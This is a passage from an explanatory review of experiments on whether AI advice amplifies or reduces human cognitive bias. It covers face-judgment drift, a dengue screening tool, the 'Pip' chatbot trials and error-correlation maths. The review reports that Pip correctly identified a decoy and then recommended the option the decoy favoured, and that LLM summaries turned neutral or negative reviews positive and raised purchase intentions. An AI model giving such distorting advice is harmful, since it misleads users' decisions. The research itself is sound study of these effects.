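Then 50 new users judged 150 groups alone and 300 more with the network's advice, answering once before they saw the advice and again after. Working alone, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In the 300 judgments with advice, their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time, rising from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last.

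This rise in users' first answers is drift, one of the four senses of "amplification" described earlier. The advice also had an immediate effect. Users changed their answer in 33% of the cases where the network disagreed with them and almost never when it agreed. If they switched equally readily in both directions, this would have added about 0.33 × (65.3 − 56.3) = 3 percentage points, making about 59% of their final answers "more sad". On that estimate, the joint decisions were about 9 points more biased than the users' unaided ones, with drift accounting for roughly two thirds of the increase.

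The new users had almost no bias for the network to amplify. They leaned slightly towards "more sad" in their first unaided block (52%), but this lean disappeared with practice. Glickman and Sharot describe the result as an increase in people's initial bias. That is true of the whole chain, which began with a 3-point bias in one group and ended with a 6-point bias in another, but the network created the new users' bias rather than enlarging it.

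Adopting the network's bias may also have been reasonable. The researchers told users that the network had been trained for the task, and it was right 66% of the time, compared with 63% for the people who had labelled the faces. Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that it can be rational to learn from an advisor one believes to be better, even when the advisor is biased.

### Why noisy labels made the network more biased

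The researchers trained the network on four sets of labels to find out why it exaggerated the bias. In the table, bias is the percentage of "more sad" answers minus 50.

| Training labels | Labels that were right | Bias in the labels | Network's accuracy | Network's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| True answers, with 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
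| Random answers, 53% "more sad" | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

The network trained on random labels classified every group as "more sad". Training adjusts a network to match its labels as often as possible. Because random labels have no connection with the faces, the best strategy is to give the more common label every time, which matches 53% of the labels. Giving each label as often as it occurs would match only 0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2%.

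When 97% of the labels are right, the faces almost always predict the label, so the network gains little by favouring the more common label. People's answers fall between these extremes. A network trained on them can use the faces in clear cases, but in many ambiguous cases it does best to choose "more sad".

Three of these sets of labels had the same 3-point bias, but the networks trained on them had biases of 3, 15 and 50 points. A developer therefore could not predict a model's bias by measuring only the bias in its labels. The model's bias also depends on how noisy the labels are, and human judgments on difficult cases are usually noisy.

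### Human advisors and swapped descriptions

Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with people in place of the network. These participants studied 100 groups with the original participants' answers, then judged ten new groups each. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more than the original participants' 53%. Another 50 users received these people's answers as advice, and the users' own first answers hardly changed.

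In two more versions, the researchers misled users about who was advising them. The table compares all four versions. The last column is the drift divided by the advisor's bias.

| Source of advice | What users believed | Advisor's bias (points) | Switched when advice disagreed | Drift (points) | Share of bias picked up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 15.3 | 33% | 6.4 | 0.42 |
| Network | another person | 15.3 | 17% | 3.9 | 0.25 |
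| People | AI | 4.8 | 32% | 2.5 | 0.52 |
| People | another person | 4.8 | 11% | 0.9 | 0.18 |

Glickman and Sharot conclude that the advice itself and its description as coming from an AI or a person both contributed to the drift. The description seems to have affected how much of the advisor's bias users picked up. They picked up roughly half when they thought the advisor was an AI and about a fifth when they thought it was a person, regardless of which it really was. The network seems to have caused more drift mainly because its answers were three times as biased as the human ones. The half and the fifth are rough estimates because they are ratios of small, uncertain numbers.

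The lack of drift with human advisors is also only weak evidence that people don't learn bias from each other. If users had picked up 42% of the human advisors' bias, they would have drifted by only 2 points, which is within the 95% confidence interval for the actual drift (−1 to 3 points).

### Groups of people can amplify bias too

In *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks* (2023), Hardy, Thompson and colleagues found amplification with no AI involved. They showed 2,400 people displays of 100 blue and green dots for one second and asked which colour was more common. Everyone earned money for right answers, and some also earned money for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered. The extra payment gave them no reason to answer wrongly, but it still made them favour the paid colour.

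Some participants worked alone, while others belonged to networks in which each wave of eight people saw how the previous eight had judged the same display. Among people with the extra payment, those working alone chose the paid colour 56.2% of the time and those in networks 61.8%. The networks also improved accuracy, from 60.8% to 64.6%. In a second experiment, with 2,464 people, networks again increased both accuracy and how often people chose the paid colour.

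The researchers' mathematical model explains why bias and accuracy rose together. If k of n earlier participants chose green, the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that the next person chooses green are:

log-odds = α(k − n/2) + γ + β

Here α is the influence of each earlier answer, γ is the evidence from the display, and β is the person's own bias. Suppose the display gives no useful evidence and β is 0.25, so a person working alone would choose green 56% of the time. If six of the previous eight people chose green and α is 0.2, the log-odds are 0.2 × 2 + 0.25 = 0.65, and the chance of choosing green is 66%. But those six answers also reflect the earlier participants' bias, so someone who shares that bias and takes the answers at face value counts it twice.

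Pooling people's judgments makes their bias worse, because it averages out noise but keeps both the evidence and any shared bias. If eight people each choose the paid colour 56.2% of the time on an uninformative display, the majority will favour it about 63% of the time, with ties broken at random. The neural network exaggerated people's bias in much the same way.

This helps reconcile the two studies. Glickman and Sharot's users saw one person's answer at a time, so the noise had not averaged out, while Hardy and colleagues' participants saw eight answers at once. Glickman and Sharot also measured drift in users' own judgment, by having them judge new faces before seeing any advice on them. Hardy and colleagues measured the joint decision, because their participants saw answers about the same display they were judging. Together, the studies suggest that amplification depends more on whether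 the advisor combines many judgments with a shared bias than on whether it is a machine.

Hardy and colleagues removed most of the added bias by changing which answers people saw. They gave more weight to answers that were rarer in a person's own network than in the wider population. In the second experiment, people working alone chose the paid colour 54.0% of the time, those in ordinary networks 56.7%, and those in adjusted networks 54.5%. People in adjusted networks kept most of the accuracy gain, with 62.1% of answers right, compared with 63.0% in ordinary networks and 57.4% for people working alone.

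### Biased advice and noisy advice

A network that is often wrong might distort people's judgment simply by confusing them. Glickman and Sharot tested this by asking 120 people to estimate what percentage of 100 moving dots were travelling right. Participants made 30 estimates alone, then 30 with each of three simulated advisors, in varying order. The table gives the bias and average error size, in percentage points, of the estimates they made before seeing each piece of advice.

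| Advisor | Advice | User's bias | User's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | +0.6 | 15.0 |
| Accurate | always right | +1.3 | 13.5 |
| Biased | 25 points too high on average | +2.7 | 14.7 |
| Noisy | wrong by 25 points on average, in either direction | +1.2 | 14.4 |

Only the biased advisor significantly increased users' bias. The noisy advisor's errors were just as large, so the increase must have come from the direction of the biased advisor's errors.

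The effect was much smaller than with the faces. Users' estimates shifted by 2 points towards those of an advisor whose bias was 25 points, or 8% of the way. In a follow-up, 50 people used only the biased advisor for five blocks. Their average bias was 5 points, and it grew by about one point per block. In the original experiment, the biased advisor did not make users' own estimates less accurate overall, because a 2-point shift is small compared with a typical error of 15 points.

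The table also leaves out the immediate effect of the advice, which depended on the weight users gave it. Even a weight of 0.2 on the biased advisor would have produced a joint bias of 0.8 × 2.7 + 0.2 × 25 = 7.2 points. The weight therefore matters more than the drift for the quality of the advised decisions.

Afterwards, participants reported that the accurate advisor had influenced them more than the biased one had. Glickman and Sharot calculate that the two had been equally influential, and conclude that people underestimated the biased advisor's effect.

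The calculation is questionable because it compares a change in bias with a change in accuracy. One version divides the change in bias by participants' initial bias, which was close to zero. Participants may also have taken "influenced" to mean how much weight they deliberately gave the advice. A simpler comparison is more convincing. Participants did not rate the biased advisor as significantly more influential than the noisy one, although only the biased advisor shifted their estimates in a consistent direction.

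### Pictures of financial managers

Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used program that generates images from descriptions. They prompted an old version, 2.1, for photos of a financial manager, and 85% of the images showed white men. In the United States, men of all ethnicities make up only 44% of financial managers.

The researchers then showed 100 people six faces and asked which person was most likely to be a financial manager. The faces were of a man and a woman from each of three groups: white, Asian and Black. Participants answered 100 such questions, looked at either the generated photos or abstract patterns, and then answered 100 more. The photos appeared three at a time for 1.5 seconds, over 100 trials.

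People who saw the photos chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing them and 38.2% afterwards. Among those who saw patterns, the figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between these changes was statistically significant, and the researchers found a similar effect in a follow-up.

This result is closer to everyday life than the face and dot tasks, but harder to interpret as bias. Glickman and Sharot argue from demographic data that the white man is not the correct default answer when people choose which of six strangers is a financial manager, but they acknowledge that the question has no definitive answer. People's judgments moved towards the images, but whether they moved further from the truth depends on the chosen standard. Participants saw the images between decisions, not as advice, so a biased model may be able to influence people who never ask it for help.

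### A screening tool that favours dengue

The November 2025 screening study by von Felten and colleagues tested a bias in the advice alongside a human bias, base rate neglect. Its 46 users diagnosed a cold, influenza or dengue with help from a balanced tool and from one trained mostly on dengue. The following estimates from the study's regression results show how many times users chose dengue for every 100 times they chose a cold, leaving aside changes over time.

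| Tool | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 63 | 50 |
| Trained mostly on dengue | 70 | 110 |

Von Felten and colleagues report that the dengue-heavy training doubled the odds of choosing dengue after advice, compared with the balanced tool. Advice from the balanced tool multiplied the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by 0.79, and advice from the dengue-heavy tool by 0.79 × 2.00 = 1.58. Seeing the biased advice therefore raised the odds by 58%, which is still a large effect.

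As users worked through the patients, their odds of choosing dengue before getting advice fell with the balanced tool and rose with the dengue-heavy one. The researchers take this as evidence that users had begun to associate vague symptoms with dengue and that the tool had amplified their neglect of base rates.

That interpretation has two problems. First, by the researchers' own test, users did not initially neglect dengue's rarity, because they chose it clearly less often than a cold. By a stricter test, 63 dengue diagnoses for every 100 colds would be considerable neglect, since dengue was described as very rare in Europe. Second, users did fail the researchers' test for influenza, which they initially chose about as often as a cold, but the biased advice changed almost nothing there, multiplying the odds of influenza over a cold by only 0.82 × 1.24 = 1.02. The tool's effect was therefore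 largest where users had shown less neglect.

The evidence for the change over time is also fairly weak. The researchers call all their tests of compounding exploratory because they had changed their registered analysis. Letting the effects of the tool and the advice vary over time improved the fit only modestly (p = 0.027). The regression they describe has no term for differences between individual users, so it treats about 11,000 answers from 46 people as independent, which usually makes results look more certain than they are.

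The dengue-heavy condition included more patients who had dengue, so some of the extra dengue diagnoses may have been correct, but the reliance ratios suggest that many were wrong. Users accepted 12% of the dengue-heavy tool's useful corrections and 25% of its harmful ones. With the balanced tool, they accepted 55% of the useful corrections and 42% of the harmful ones. Users followed the dengue-heavy tool less often and were worse at telling when to follow it. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that users noticed its one-sidedness and lost confidence in it. This could explain why they rejected so much right advice, but not why they accepted wrong advice more often than right advice.

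The study gives good evidence that biased advice moved the joint decisions towards dengue, and tentative evidence that it also changed users' first answers. It doesn't establish that the two biases reinforced each other. An experimenter could test this by measuring each user's base rate neglect beforehand, or varying it with training, and checking whether the same advice has a greater effect on users who neglect base rates more.

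### What further rounds of training might do

Glickman and Sharot warn of a "snowball effect", in which small errors grow into much larger ones. Their face experiment covered one round of this feedback, in which bias passed from people to a network and then to new users. They did not train a second network on the new users' answers.

A rough calculation suggests that the bias would have kept growing if they had. The network multiplied the bias in its labels by about 5, and users picked up about 42% of the network's bias, so each full cycle would multiply the human bias by about 2.1. The new users' bias of 6.4 points would produce a second network with a bias of 32 points, which would classify 82% of groups as "more sad". Its users would drift by about 13 points, and a third network would reach the maximum bias of 50 points, classifying every group as "more sad".

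Neither multiplier is likely to stay constant. As labels become more consistent, a network gains less from guessing the more common one. Users may also stop trusting a model that gives the same answer almost every time, as many of von Felten and colleagues' users apparently did. A bias of 15 points probably spreads more easily than one of 32 because it is harder to notice. Developers could also break the loop by checking some labels against the true answers, when those exist.

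### Summaries that make reviews more positive

These experiments used simple classifiers, prepared advice or generated images. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (December 2025), Alessa, Somane and colleagues reported that summaries written by language models changed the overall sentiment of the source text in 26% of cases, for example from neutral to positive.

To see whether this affected decisions, the researchers picked neutral or negative product reviews that a model had summarized as positive. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either the original reviews or the summaries, for products such as headsets and radios. They said they would buy the product in 52% of cases after reading an original review and in 84% after reading a summary. In their reply to the paper's peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues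 add that the positive summaries raised the price people were willing to pay by 4.5%.

The paper's abstract describes this as people being "32% more likely" to buy after reading a model's summary. The difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 60%. More importantly, it applies only to summaries selected because they had become more positive. A person who reads a positive summary without seeing the review has little chance to notice the distortion, and wanting to buy the product is a sensible response to what they read. The experiment therefore shows how a model's bias can affect a decision even when the user isn't biased.

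The selected cases were also uncommon. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gives figures for four models, all now outdated. Only about 4% of their summaries of Amazon reviews turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The most common change was from positive to neutral, at 6% to 7% for three models and 21% for the fourth. If summaries raise purchases by 32 percentage points in 4% of cases, the average increase is only 1.3 points, and the more frequent changes in the other direction could cancel or reverse it.

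Some of the measured changes in sentiment may be classification errors. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to classify the sentiment of each review and summary, and its labels matched customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it made independent errors on 8% of texts, a review and its summary would get different labels about 15% of the time even if the sentiment never changed. The researchers measured about this rate for three of the four models on Amazon reviews. The errors on a review and its summary are probably not independent, so the number of false changes should be lower, but it may still be considerable.

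One peer reviewer objected that the study did not compare the models with people who write summaries. Alessa and colleagues replied that companies use language models to summarize more text than people feasibly could, so what matters is whether the models' biases are acceptable. This reply is fair for a shop deciding whether to display automatic summaries. But the purchase experiment also needed a group that read accurate summaries, because without one, the 32-point difference could partly reflect the change from a long, rambling review to a short, clear text.

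## Experiments in which model advice reduced a user's bias

A model can reduce a user's bias in at least three ways. It can supply the right answer, as the accurate advisor did in Glickman and Sharot's moving-dots task. It can lean the opposite way from the user, which offsets the user's bias only if the two biases are roughly the same size. Or it can withhold its answer and prompt the user to think more, which works only if the user can find the answer by thinking about it.

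### One chatbot and four biases

The Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, ran an experiment in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States, reported in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). Participants made hypothetical decisions. A control group worked alone. A second group could choose to consult "Pip", a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A third group had to send Pip at least one message before answering, and a request for help was already typed in. A fourth group had to use a version of Pip that asked questions instead of giving answers.

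Each scenario had two versions, and the researchers measured bias as the difference between people's answers to them.

The sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue with something because of money already spent on it. Participants imagined they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then heard that the local library was offering a better room free. In the scenario, half had paid a non-refundable 300 dollars or pounds for the hotel, and the rest had paid 30 and owed another 270.

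Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result instead of by what was known at the time. Participants imagined driving a taxi to the airport by a route that made 11% of drivers late, when the alternative made 15% late. Half read that the passenger caught the flight, and half read that the passenger missed it. They then chose a route for the next trip. One late arrival is little reason to switch to the route that makes more drivers late.

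In the anchoring task, participants said whether the United States has more or fewer than either 100 or 50,000 births a day, and then estimated the number. They were told that the comparison figure was random. The correct answer is about 9,900.

The decoy effect occurs when an inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. Participants chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a combined print and online subscription for $125. Half also saw a decoy, the print edition alone for $125.

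The table shows how much people's answers differed between the two versions. The figures are in percentage points, except for anchoring, where they are differences between median estimates. Some figures come from the published charts and the rest from the regression results.

| Bias | No model | Pip optional | Pip required | Pip only asked questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost (chose the hotel) | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
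| Outcome bias (chose the worse route) | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Anchoring (births per day) | 24,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Decoy (did not choose the cheap option) | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |

Required advice significantly reduced three of the biases and increased the fourth. Optional advice clearly changed only anchoring and the decoy effect, partly because some people never clicked to see it. The version that asked questions did not significantly change any of the four.

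### Supplying the right answer

In the sunk cost scenario, Pip's advice was that the library was the better choice, however much the club had already spent. The regression results imply that required advice cut the share of people keeping the hotel from about 52% to 32% when they had paid the full fee, and from 23% to 16% when they had paid the deposit. So people chose better in both versions, and their choices differed less between the two.

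However, the 29-point gap probably overstates the original bias. People who had paid 300 could use the hotel at no further cost, while those who had paid 30 still owed 270. Someone who preferred the hotel for other reasons would sensibly be more willing to choose it when they owed nothing more. A cleaner test would vary the money already spent and keep the remaining cost the same.

Outcome bias fell more, from 32 points to 10, but it is harder to tell how many people chose the better route. The labels in the regression table contradict the researchers' description of which outcome led people to switch, so only the size of the gap is reliable.

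Anchoring almost disappeared when advice was required. On the measure that gave 0.36 for the wheel of fortune, it was 0.48 without the model, which is typical for people, and 0.04 with required advice. As the Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) points out, people in this group will have seen the correct figure in the chat. Medians may also exaggerate the improvement. If 60% of participants copied Pip's answer and the other 40% ignored it, the median would be about 9,900 after either anchor, even though that 40% were as anchored as before.

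The optional group did better than the control group on this question but worse than the required group, as one would expect if the benefit came from reading the number.

*GenAI Improves Decision-Making* (Wyszynski, Westermann and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit with ChatGPT. The 434 participants made decisions, had one exchange with the chatbot, and decided again. With ordinary instructions, ChatGPT significantly reduced the effect of cognitive biases in every scenario. But all the participants used ChatGPT, so some of the improvement may have come from considering the same problem twice.

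The timing of accurate advice can also matter. Joaquin (2023), in *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice*, studied conservatism bias, the tendency to adjust one's beliefs too little when new information arrives. Participants made investment estimates and received accurate advice from an algorithm before forming their own estimate, after forming it, or not at all. Advice reduced the bias only when people saw it first. Those who had already made an estimate stayed close to it and did not do significantly better than people without advice.

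All of this depends on the model being right. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two providers of funds that tracked the same index. One charged a lower fee on each purchase, and the other took a smaller share of the final value. For any given investment, one provider was better whatever the market did, but it was hard to tell which.

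Suppose provider A takes 2 from each payment and 10% of the final value, and provider B takes 10 from each payment and 2% of the final value. The fund's growth multiplies both results equally, so the comparison depends only on the fees:

payments of 50: A leaves (50 − 2) × 0.90 = 43.2, and B leaves (50 − 10) × 0.98 = 39.2

payments of 200: A leaves (200 − 2) × 0.90 = 178.2, and B leaves (200 − 10) × 0.98 = 186.2

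Provider A is better for the smaller investor and provider B for the larger one. When a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini promoted the better provider, the share of participants choosing it rose by 23.6 percentage points compared with no advice. When the chatbot promoted the worse provider, the share choosing the better one fell by 29.3 points. Telling participants that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice did not reduce its influence.

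Choosing the worse fund is a mistake but not necessarily a bias, so this experiment does not directly measure whether biases cancel. It shows that people who accept a chatbot's useful corrections may accept its harmful ones just as readily.

### Naming the decoy and recommending what it favours

The chatbot Pip increased the decoy effect even though it could identify the decoy. In the Behavioural Insights Team's own trials, Pip correctly explained that the print-only option pushes people towards the combined subscription, but then called the combined subscription "the most logical choice, based on a direct comparison".

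Print and online access together are obviously better than print alone at the same price, but that doesn't help someone considering the cheaper online subscription decide whether adding print is worth another $66. The decoy works by drawing attention to the easy comparison and away from the difficult one, and Pip's advice did the same.

When there was no decoy, Pip sometimes described the $125 option as a price anchor that made the $59 option look cheap, and treated this as a reason to choose it. The researchers consider this a misuse of the concept of anchoring.

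The regression results suggest that both kinds of advice affected people's choices. Without the decoy, about 78% of the control group and 85% of the required group chose the cheap option. With the decoy, 68% and 55% did. The gap between the two versions was therefore 10 points in the control group and 30 in the required group. Of that 20-point increase, 7 points came from advice in the version without a decoy and 13 from advice in the version with one.

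This is compounding by the definition used here, because people's choices depended more on the decoy with the model's help than without it. But the control group did not show the classic decoy effect. The decoy did not increase the share of people choosing the combined subscription, so the 10-point fall in the share choosing the cheap subscription must reflect people who chose the decoy itself, perhaps because some of them wanted a paper magazine.

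### Who finished the experiment

Using Pip took time, and many people gave up. Of those who started, 94% of the control group finished, compared with 83% of the optional group, 70% of the required group and 65% of the group whose chatbot only asked questions. The median participant took about six minutes in the control group and almost ten in the required and question-only groups.

Dropout matters because the people who quit may have been unusually prone to these biases. Finishers were younger than those who quit, less likely to have a job and more likely to have an above-average income. The four groups of finishers looked similar in age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could have differed in patience or interest in puzzles. The Behavioural Insights Team calculated that, under worst-case assumptions about dropout, some of the effects could shrink substantially or even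 reverse.

A rough calculation shows that those assumptions would have to be extreme. Suppose the advice had no effect, and the required group's sunk cost gap was 16 points, compared with 29 in the control group, only because more biased people had quit. If everyone who finished with Pip would also have finished without it, about 26% of the control group's finishers would have quit if they had been in the required group. Those people would need a gap of 66 points to raise the control group's average from 16 to 29. For outcome bias, they would need a gap of 95 points, which would mean that nearly all of them changed route after a missed flight and almost none did without one.

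Dropout could therefore explain some of these improvements, but probably not all of them. The results still apply only to people willing to wait for a chatbot.

### Two more questions without the chatbot

After these scenarios, the researchers removed Pip and gave everyone two new questions. One was a choice between gym memberships, with a decoy for half the participants. The other asked how likely participants were to see a film after reading terrible reviews, when they had or had not already bought a non-refundable ticket.

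The groups did not differ significantly on either question. People who got good advice about the hotel were no better at ignoring the cost of the ticket, and those who got bad advice about the magazine were no more susceptible to the next decoy. The simplest explanation is that Pip helped people answer a particular question, but they did not learn a general rule from it.

The film question is a weak test of learning because even someone with no sunk cost bias would be more likely to go if they already had a ticket and didn't need to buy one. The researchers also asked only one question for each of the two biases, and they did not retest outcome bias or anchoring. They could easily have missed a small lasting effect.

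### Supplying an opposite lean

*Effective but untrustworthy* (Shirasuna, Honda and Kagawa, 2025) tested whether opposite biases, which can cancel arithmetically, also cancel with real users. The experiment showed 512 people in Japan images of dark and light tiles that represented a patient's cells. The patient had a disease if more than half the tiles were dark. Participants judged 82 images alone, then 82 with a simulated AI's diagnoses, then 82 alone again.

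The researchers estimated each person's threshold, the percentage of dark tiles at which they switched from "negative" to "positive". Most people had a threshold slightly below 50%, so they diagnosed the disease too readily. Each simulated AI also had its own threshold. The table shows the results while participants could see the AI's advice. Accuracy covers only the difficult images, which had 43% to 53% dark tiles.

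| AI's threshold | Users' average threshold | Users' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44.3% | 51.3% |
| 45% | 46.2% | 61.5% |
| 50% (accurate) | 48.0% | 75.7% |
| 55% | 49.4% | 73.8% |
| 60% | 49.2% | 70.2% |

An AI biased in the opposite direction brought users' thresholds closest to 50%, but users gave the most correct answers with the accurate AI. An AI with a threshold of 55% gives wrong advice about every patient between 50% and 55%, so users who follow it become less biased partly by making new mistakes.

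Shirasuna and colleagues describe a moderate opposite bias as about as effective as accurate advice, but their choice of difficult images favoured the biased advice. Those images had between 43% and 53% dark tiles, and of the whole percentages in that range, seven are below 50 and three are above. Leaving aside images with exactly 50% dark tiles, someone who always answered "negative" would therefore be right about 70% of the time. Both AIs that leaned towards "negative" gave that answer for every difficult image, so their users could score well without telling the images apart. A range with equal numbers on each side of 50 would have been fairer.

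This experiment also gave stronger evidence for compounding than for cancellation, because the users' thresholds shifted by clearly more than the statistical uncertainty only with the two AIs that shared the users' lean.

Users also put less trust in the advice that could have corrected them. The more readily a person diagnosed the disease when working alone, the more they trusted AIs that overdiagnosed it and the less they trusted AIs that underdiagnosed it. The correlations between people's initial thresholds and their trust ranged from 0.41 to 0.51 in absolute value. A developer who wanted to correct users with an oppositely biased AI would need to measure each user's bias and then persuade the user to accept advice that seemed wrong to them.

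*Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* (2025) reports randomized trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with versions of GPT-4o that had different political leanings. People performed better, engaged more and showed less bias in their evaluations with a partisan assistant than with a neutral one, especially when the assistant opposed their views. But they underrated the partisan assistants and overrated the neutral ones. Using two assistants, with biases on either side of the participant's own position, closed this gap between perceived and actual performance.

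These results are consistent with the biases cancelling, since an opposing assistant helped most. But they could also mean that an assistant with obvious opinions makes people read more critically. The trials' report favours this second explanation, arguing that neutral systems may make people less engaged. If so, the opposing assistant helped by prompting more thought, and users need not have moved towards its position at all. Because the comparison was with a neutral assistant, the results also don't show how biased the participants would have been with no assistant.

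The benefits are consistent with Fisher and colleagues' finding that partisan models changed how people divided a city budget. An assistant whose bias opposes the user's can help the user evaluate information and still shift their political choices toward its own bias.

### Prompting more thought

The version of Pip that only asked questions tested this approach directly. It was instructed to ask questions such as "How would this look from another person's point of view?" and to name common decision traps without recommending an answer. It had no significant effect on any of the four biases, which suggests that general encouragement to reflect is not enough.

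On the births question, participants in this group lacked a fact that the required group received, but they could still have made a reasonable estimate. If about 340 million people live in the United States and a typical life lasts 80 years, there should be roughly 340 million / 80 = 4.25 million births a year, or 11,600 a day. A chatbot that suggested this calculation might have reduced anchoring without giving the answer, but Pip's instructions were the same for every scenario and contained no such method.

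Reflection did change people's answers to a moral dilemma. Participants judged whether it was acceptable to save five people from a runaway train by switching it onto a track where it would kill one person, or by pushing a man in front of it. Acceptance of the two actions differed by about 71 percentage points in the control group and about 56 in the group with the reflective Pip. The Behavioural Insights Team suggests Pip's questions led people to consider what the two cases had in common. The smaller gap doesn't clearly show less bias, though, because many philosophers think pushing someone is morally different from switching a track.

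Wyszynski and colleagues also tested instructions that made ChatGPT encourage reflection. Contrary to their expectations, these instructions did not work better than ChatGPT's ordinary ones. Neither experiment gives much support to the idea that a chatbot reduces bias more when it withholds its opinion.

People may reason better if they have time to work alone before using a model. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read documents of varying reliability and write an essay defending a decision on a civic issue. Each participant had 10 or 30 minutes, with access to a language model during the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

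People who had the model from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone when given 10 minutes, but when given 30 they wrote worse essays and remembered less of the documents. The extra time greatly improved the essays of people who began alone but did little for the others. Some of the people who began alone never had the model, so the benefit seems to come from working independently first rather than from the model's later help. Essay scores reflect the quality of reasoning in general, so they don't show that any particular bias shrank.

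Zhi and colleagues' participants benefited from starting alone, whereas in Joaquin's study advice worked only when it came first. Joaquin's participants needed an accurate number, and making their own estimates first made them less likely to accept it. Zhi and colleagues' participants had to weigh conflicting arguments, which is difficult to do well without reading them.

### Changing the order of the cases

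An older approach gave users no advice. Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, studied how people's earlier decisions affect their later ones. An admissions officer may judge an average application differently after rejecting ten weak ones than after reading ten strong ones. They found signs of this in 26,174 decisions by 117 reviewers for a graduate programme at a US university.

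The researchers considered it unethical to experiment on real applicants, so they asked 90 online workers to read product reviews and say whether the products interested them. One program estimated how much a worker's recent decisions were influencing them, and another chose which review to display next. Compared with a random order, this raised the workers' agreement with the original reviewers' ratings by about 7 percentage points. Alternating strong and weak reviews raised it by 3.

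Echterhoff and colleagues also report less anchoring, which they measured as the correlation between a person's current decision and the number of decisions since their last positive one. With the better of two versions of their method, the correlation fell in size from 0.22 to 0.15. But the program could have caused this drop without affecting anyone's judgment. If it shows a good product after a run of bad ones, people will tend to answer positively when they have gone longest without doing so, which weakens the correlation.

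The increase in agreement is better evidence that the order helped, although a person can reasonably be uninterested in a book that someone else rated highly. The method also prevents users from over-relying on recommendations, because they never see any. The program that chooses the order still needs a good estimate of each case's quality, and a biased estimate could influence users without their knowing that a model was involved.

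## Why shared mistakes limit what a person and a model can gain together

Even a user who handles advice perfectly can gain only where the model's errors differ from their own. Error correlation, written ρ, measures how much the two sets of errors have in common. When ρ is 1, the errors always rise and fall together and the advice adds nothing new, while at 0, knowing one party's error on a case doesn't help predict the other's.

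### Averaging two estimates

Suppose the teacher and a model mark the same essays. Neither is biased, and the errors of each have variance σ². If the teacher moves halfway to the model's mark, the joint error is half the sum of the two errors, and its variance is:

(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) / 4 = σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

The table shows the result when each party is typically off by 10 marks.

| Error correlation | Joint variance | Typical joint error | Reduction |
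|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50σ² | 7.1 marks | 29% |
| 0.2 | 0.60σ² | 7.7 marks | 23% |
| 0.96 | 0.98σ² | 9.9 marks | 1% |

Asking more models does not remove the limit set by shared mistakes. If each party's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average error never falls below ρσ², however many parties there are.

The correlation ρ measures each party's errors relative to that party's own average error, so a constant bias does not affect it. Even when ρ is 0, the two parties can share a bias that remains after averaging their judgments. Biases that vary between cases do affect ρ. If both parties give long essays 10 marks too many and short ones 10 too few, neither is biased on average, but their errors are correlated and averaging their marks cannot remove the pattern.

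### A noisier partner

When one party is more accurate, the best weights are unequal. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of research on combining predictions, Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for two forecasts in 1969. If s is the smaller standard deviation (the typical error) and L the larger, the noisier party should get a weight of:

(s² − ρsL) / (s² + L² − 2ρsL)

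This is positive only if ρ is below s/L. With typical errors of 10 and 20 marks, the limit is 0.5.

| Error correlation | Best weight on the noisier party | Typical joint error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 8.9 marks |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 9.6 marks |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10.0 marks |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 8.9 marks |

The negative weight is correct because, at a correlation of 0.8, the noisier party tends to make the same error as the better one, only larger. If the better party gives an essay 50 marks and the noisier one gives it 62, both are probably too high, and the best estimate is 46. Few users would think to move an estimate away from advice. A user who assumed the errors were unrelated would give the noisier party a weight of 0.20 and have a typical error of 11.5 marks, which is larger than the better party's error alone.

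The same limit applies when the model is more accurate than the person. The nurse, whose predictions are typically off by 4 days, should move 80% of the way toward the prediction of a model that is typically off by 2, but only if their errors are unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the nurse should adopt the model's prediction unchanged.

In practice, the correlation is hard to estimate. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 and the teacher has 30 essays with official marks. Her estimate could easily fall anywhere from 0.17 to 0.73, which would put the best weight on the noisier party anywhere from +0.15 to −0.22. *Forecast combinations* reports that methods that ignore the correlation have often done better than methods that try to use it.

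### Yes-or-no answers

For yes-or-no questions, the error correlation measures how often the two parties are wrong on the same cases. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂:

share both wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

For two parties who are each right 80% of the time, this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

| Error correlation | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Accuracy of a perfect choice | Accuracy when they agree |
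|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0% | 32.0% | 4.0% | 96.0% | 94% |
| 0.41 | 70.6% | 18.9% | 10.6% | 89.4% | 87% |
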